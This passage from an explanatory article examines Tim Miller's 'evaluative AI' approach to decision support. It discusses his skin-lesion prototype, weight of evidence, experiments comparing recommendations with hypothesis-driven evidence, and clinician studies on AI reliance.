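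Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists raises a bigger difficulty. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller rightly uses this to show the value of negative evidence. But a recommendation could also serve as the conclusion to be tested, if the tool showed the evidence against it. Evaluative AI withholds a recommendation and supplies evidence on both sides, and Rudolph's result supports only the second of these changes.

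### A tool for diagnosing skin lesions

Miller sketches a simple prototype based on a 2018 public challenge in diagnosing skin lesions. The task is to assign a magnified image of a lesion to one of seven categories, using additional details such as the lesion's location on the body. A recommendation-driven tool would name the most likely category and perhaps highlight parts of the image.

The prototype lists all seven and puts three in bold as worth considering: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. Miller admits that these three would be unlikely to come up together. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the prototype lists the evidence for and against it. The lesion's location on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then select melanoma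 and compare the evidence. She makes the diagnosis herself, using any relevant information the tool lacks.

The shortlist is meant to stop her fixating on a single answer. But it is still a kind of recommendation, and she may never select the right diagnosis if it is one of the four not in bold. The lists can also be wrong, since they too come from a model. Miller writes that evaluative AI helps with over-reliance because there is no recommendation to follow. That is true almost by definition, but withholding an answer doesn't help a doctor who is misled by bad evidence.

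### Five kinds of support compared

Miller compares evaluative AI with four existing kinds of support, using six criteria drawn mostly from a list of ten issues in decision making by the psychologists Frank Yates and Georges Potworowski. In the comparison, "partly" means that the tool helps only with the option it recommends.

| Does the tool help people to … | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation | Readable model | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
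|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find options and narrow them down? | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| identify possible outcomes? | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| judge which outcomes are likely? | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| see how each option affects the people concerned? | no | no | no | no | no |
| weigh options against each other? | no | partly | no | partly | yes |
| understand how the tool works and when it fails? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

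Evaluative AI does no better than the other approaches in the fourth row, which can matter as much as the other rows. A doctor deciding whether to cut out a lesion on someone's face has to weigh the harm of a needless scar against the harm of a missed cancer, and she cannot learn from two lists of symptoms how much the patient would mind either.

The table describes what each design is meant to do, and Miller assigned the marks himself. Some are generous. He gives evaluative AI a "yes" in the last row, but the lesion screen would not show a doctor how the tool arrives at its evidence or when it tends to be wrong.

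### Where it applies, and two objections

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. Bluster may be more useful when little is at stake or time is short, as when a driver approaching a junction needs to be told which way to turn. Recommendations may also be the best way to improve decisions made at scale.

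One of the two objections Miller raises himself is that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He calls this "a very real risk" and replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows a process they would naturally follow anyway. This is plausible for an expert who has a hypothesis and wants to check it, but less convincing for the board gamers, who may have ignored the assistant because they were confident without it. The reply depends on how people behave with such a tool, which Le, Miller and colleagues went on to test in *Towards the New XAI* (2024).

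The other objection is that evaluative AI is hard work to use. A recommendation saves effort by reducing a decision to one option and a few reasons, and Miller finds it hard to imagine that evaluative AI would be any easier. A tool can still save some effort, he says, by showing the likely hypotheses and the most important evidence first. He expects experiments to find that people opt for less work and get worse results, as he thinks they did with cognitive forcing, and says we may have to accept their reluctance if we want better decisions.

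Given that prediction, it is odd that Miller also appeals to an audience vote. During a talk, he asked more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, and only three chose Bluster. The names alone would have tilted the vote, and Miller describes Bluster as giving answers even when not confident. The audience also didn't have to make a decision with either friend's help, so they did none of the extra work that Prudence requires. The vote shows that people like the idea of Prudence, but Miller's own evidence from cognitive forcing suggests that they may like Prudence less once they have to use it.

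### Why Miller still calls it explainable AI

The first half of the title, "Explainable AI is dead", applies only to recommendations with justifications, and only for some decisions. Explanations have other uses, such as helping a regulator check a model or a scientist learn from data. Even a tool that gives no recommendation needs a model to produce its evidence, and people will need ways to understand that model.

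Miller also thinks much of his 2019 survey applies to evaluative AI. Evidence can be contrastive, for example when a doctor asks what favours melanoma over basal cell carcinoma. The tool still has to select what to show her, and she still explores the evidence through a series of questions. Many existing XAI methods could supply this evidence, including contrastive explanation, searches for similar past cases, and weight of evidence, which measures how much an observed feature raises or lowers the odds of a hypothesis.

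## Tests of evaluative AI and the work at Queensland, 2024 to 2026

Miller listed Melbourne as his affiliation on the evaluative AI preprint in early 2023 and Queensland on his January 2024 slides. According to the University of Queensland, he is Professor of Artificial Intelligence in its School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and he remains an honorary professor at Melbourne. He worked on the first controlled test of his proposal at Queensland, with Thao Le and Liz Sonenberg at Melbourne and Ronal Singh at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

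### Weight of evidence

Le and colleagues needed a model that could supply evidence for and against every option. They used weight of evidence, which for a feature x and a hypothesis h is

log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction divides how often the feature occurs when the hypothesis is true by how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

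Suppose that a third of houses sell for a high price, and that 60% of those have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the rest. A fireplace then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. It triples the odds from 1:2 to 3:2, which raises the probability from 33% to 60%. The lack of a fireplace has a weight of log (0.4/0.8), or about −0.7, and lowers the probability to 20%.

The program evaluates a house by adding up the weights of its features. This works only if the features are independent of each other, both among high-priced houses and among the rest. If old houses also tend to be badly built, the program counts some of the same evidence twice. Users can disregard a weight they think is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which the model may weight heavily but a doctor should ignore.

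If all options are equally common to begin with, the model predicts the one with the largest total. So if a tool hides its prediction but shows all the evidence, a careful user can still work out what it would have recommended.

### The house price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 lay people online to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Each participant judged 12 houses from six features, including age, location and fireplaces. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

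Participants said how likely each price was. The researchers then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident in an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Hypothesis-driven |
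|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

For the two groups that saw no prediction, "reliance" only means that their answers matched the model's.

The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better Brier scores than the recommendation group (p = 0.016) and the group with the hidden prediction (p = 0.003), and took no longer. But the improvement was small, and all three groups scored worse than 0.25, the score for being 50% confident in every answer. Since nobody worked without the model, the experiment cannot show whether any of the three designs was better than no help.

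In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their answers in writing. The hypothesis-driven group cited the model's evidence more often than the other groups on ten of the 12 houses. Some noticed that the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, which a single recommendation would not have shown. People who saw the evidence but not the prediction it supported often ignored the evidence and judged the house for themselves.

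The explanations also exposed a problem that Le and colleagues call deceptive evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high. Removing the recommendation did not prevent the error, because the evidence came from the same mistaken model.

### How often the model is right

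Le and colleagues chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about six, and did not tell participants this. The experiment therefore gave equal weight to resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. A tool in real use should be right more often, so under-reliance on it would cause more errors.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model is right a fraction q of the time, the reliance rates stay the same, and everyone who rejects a wrong prediction picks the right price. The error rates are then:

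- with recommendations, 0.739(1 − q) + 0.178q
- with hypothesis-driven support, 0.533(1 − q) + 0.244q

Recommendations and hypothesis-driven support lead to equal error rates when the model is right about 76% of the time. When the model is right half the time, recommendations lead to errors in 46% of cases and hypothesis-driven support in 39%. When it is right 90% of the time, recommendations do better, with errors in 23% of cases compared with 27%.

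The true break-even point is probably lower than 76%, because someone who rejects one wrong price can still choose the other. If, in both groups, only half of those rejections led to the right answer, recommendations would do better once the model was right more than about 61% of the time. The reliance rates might also change with a better model, since its evidence would mislead people less often. Still, the experiment is not good evidence for replacing an accurate tool's recommendations.

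### An experiment that found no benefit

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. The 375 participants, all from Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates, to make each decision matter more.

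The experiment had five groups, including one without AI. The evaluative AI group could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, while another group saw the same evidence from the start. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, a standard method that divides a model's prediction among its input features, and presented the results as bar charts and text.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
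|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Participants in that group reported no more mental effort than the others, although they took longer than people who had no AI or only a recommendation. Fifty-seven of the 91 (63%) opened the evidence in every round. Participants with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the person's characteristics when they described how they decided, which Kornowicz interprets as a sign that they left some of the thinking to the AI.

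Kornowicz regards 63% as limited engagement, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar figure as a success. About two-thirds of participants opened all the documents supplied as evidence for an AI's judgements of claims. Participants relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. The evidence was next to the claim and the explanations referred to it, which may have made it easier to use.

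### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Features shown | 6 | 20 |
| Decisions per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy | 50%, by design | 75% |
| Evidence | some visible from the start | hidden until requested |

The model's accuracy may be the most important difference. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, which is almost exactly the break-even point calculated from Le and colleagues' reliance rates. If those rates also held in the income task, neither kind of support would have a clear advantage.

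The way people got the evidence may also matter. Having to press buttons gave people the control Miller wanted for them, but also made the evidence easier to skip. Kornowicz's evidence-only group, which didn't have to press buttons, is a closer match for Le and colleagues' participants. It scored 0.016 better than the group with both a recommendation and evidence, and Le and colleagues found a similar gap of about 0.02. But with four decisions per person, a gap of 0.016 is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

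Neither experiment tested experts, and both papers acknowledge this. Miller intended evaluative AI for people who are accountable for a decision and know enough to form their own hypotheses. A member of the public guessing a stranger's income has little expertise for the tool to support.

### Changing how much evidence people require

A later experiment suggests that measuring accuracy may miss some of a recommendation's effects. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some got recommendations in one of three forms, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. The AI's prepared answers were right 70% of the time.

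Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Hypothesis-driven participants were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation. Miller had predicted this extra work, which did not appear in the house price experiment.

Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell a real theme from a false one from how much evidence they want before saying yes. They measured the second with the criterion

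c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to say yes.

Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives to the recommendation. It was 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, but this difference was not significant. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because it changes which mistakes people make but not how many.

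Whether the shift is harmful depends on the decision. People's baseline was 1.16, so they were already very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations brought them closer to neutral. That could be dangerous for a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person, but useful for a doctor who is missing tumours. The evidence that hypothesis-driven support avoids the shift is also weaker than it looks, because its effect differed from that of a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06.

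Benk and Miller write that experts were just as susceptible as novices, but their experts were lay participants who knew more about the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about trained forensic analysts.

### Letting users correct the evidence

Miller and his colleagues have also built tools for the skin cancer example in his proposal. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents EvaSKan, a web application in which the user uploads a skin image and selects one of seven diagnoses. The application then marks parts of the image and gives the weight of evidence for or against that diagnosis. In one version the features have clinical names, such as "regular pigmentation", but in the other they are only numbered, so the user has to work out from example images what "Feature 3" might be.

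The researchers tested the underlying models on 140 images but did not test the application on doctors. With the best of three image networks, the weight-of-evidence versions scored 79.5 and 80.6 on a measure that combines missed diagnoses and false alarms, compared with 80.3 for the original network. Producing evidence this way therefore lowered diagnostic accuracy only slightly or not at all. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate too, but a model can reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason.

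*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that could help with deceptive evidence. Its model identifies clinical features in the image, such as streaks or a pigment network, then uses them to make a diagnosis. If a doctor thinks the model has misread a feature, she can correct the reading, and the program updates its list of plausible diagnoses. She can also add a diagnosis or change which evidence counts for or against one. This would help when she can see the mistake, but not when the same feature misleads both her and the model. The prototype has had no user study, but Zheng and colleagues plan one with dermatologists.

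In the position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose replacing weight of evidence with a network of arguments. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics both end up with a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator with 0.31.

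A user who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument, which would give a doctor more ways to challenge the program than a list of weights does. But the program also ranks the options, and a doctor may treat the top one as a recommendation. Yin and colleagues say the ranking is not a final decision, but they report no experiment testing whether users see it that way.

### What clinicians did

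Two studies by other researchers observed clinicians using AI. Neither compared evaluative AI with recommendations, but both bear on how experts use evidence.

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a program to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment. The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but learned little of use by asking them what they needed.

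The team's first clue came from the second infant's assessment. The clinicians were slightly worried, but the program put the risk at 1%, and one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that prediction. The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised it. For the eighth infant, the program predicted a 76% risk, although the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. After studying the graph, one of them watched the video again and carried out another assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

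Sporsem and colleagues interpret these events using Miller's evaluative AI framework, since the graph let clinicians compare the program's evidence with their own judgement. But the program also gave an overall prediction, which the framework would normally leave out. The clinicians did not accept it without question, perhaps because they had already formed an opinion and could check the evidence. With nine infants and only one serious disagreement, the study cannot show whether the program improved anyone's decisions.

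*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult cases, three with AI and one without. The researchers built seven interfaces from eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the patient, risk scores and what other doctors had done. They call these kinds of information reasoning cues.

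Two of the interfaces resembled hypothesis-driven support. The doctor selected a treatment plan, and the program showed how common the plan was and what had happened to similar patients who received it. Cues helped in different ways, such as resolving contradictions or prompting doctors to consider alternatives. Doctors valued a cue more when it suited what they were trying to do and added to what they already knew. They made only five or six decisions per case with each interface, enough to study how they reasoned but too few to tell which interface led to better treatment.

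### Over-reliance on language models

Miller's other work at Queensland includes using weight of evidence to explain goal recognition, in which a program infers what someone is trying to do from their actions. The University of Queensland lists two 2026 papers on over-reliance that he wrote with Bing Tuo and Gianluca Demartini. *Easy to read, easy to trust* concerns hate speech moderation and attributes over-reliance to how easy language models' explanations are to read. *Countering the Risks of AI Overreliance*, which Brydon Wang also co-wrote, proposes using debate between several AI agents to support legal decisions.

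Trust that comes from readable prose is unwarranted in the same way as trust that comes from a polished interface, which was the example in Miller's earlier work. Evaluative AI could have this problem if a language model writes the evidence. Kornowicz used a language model to turn the evidence into text because participants in a pretest had not understood the bar charts well.
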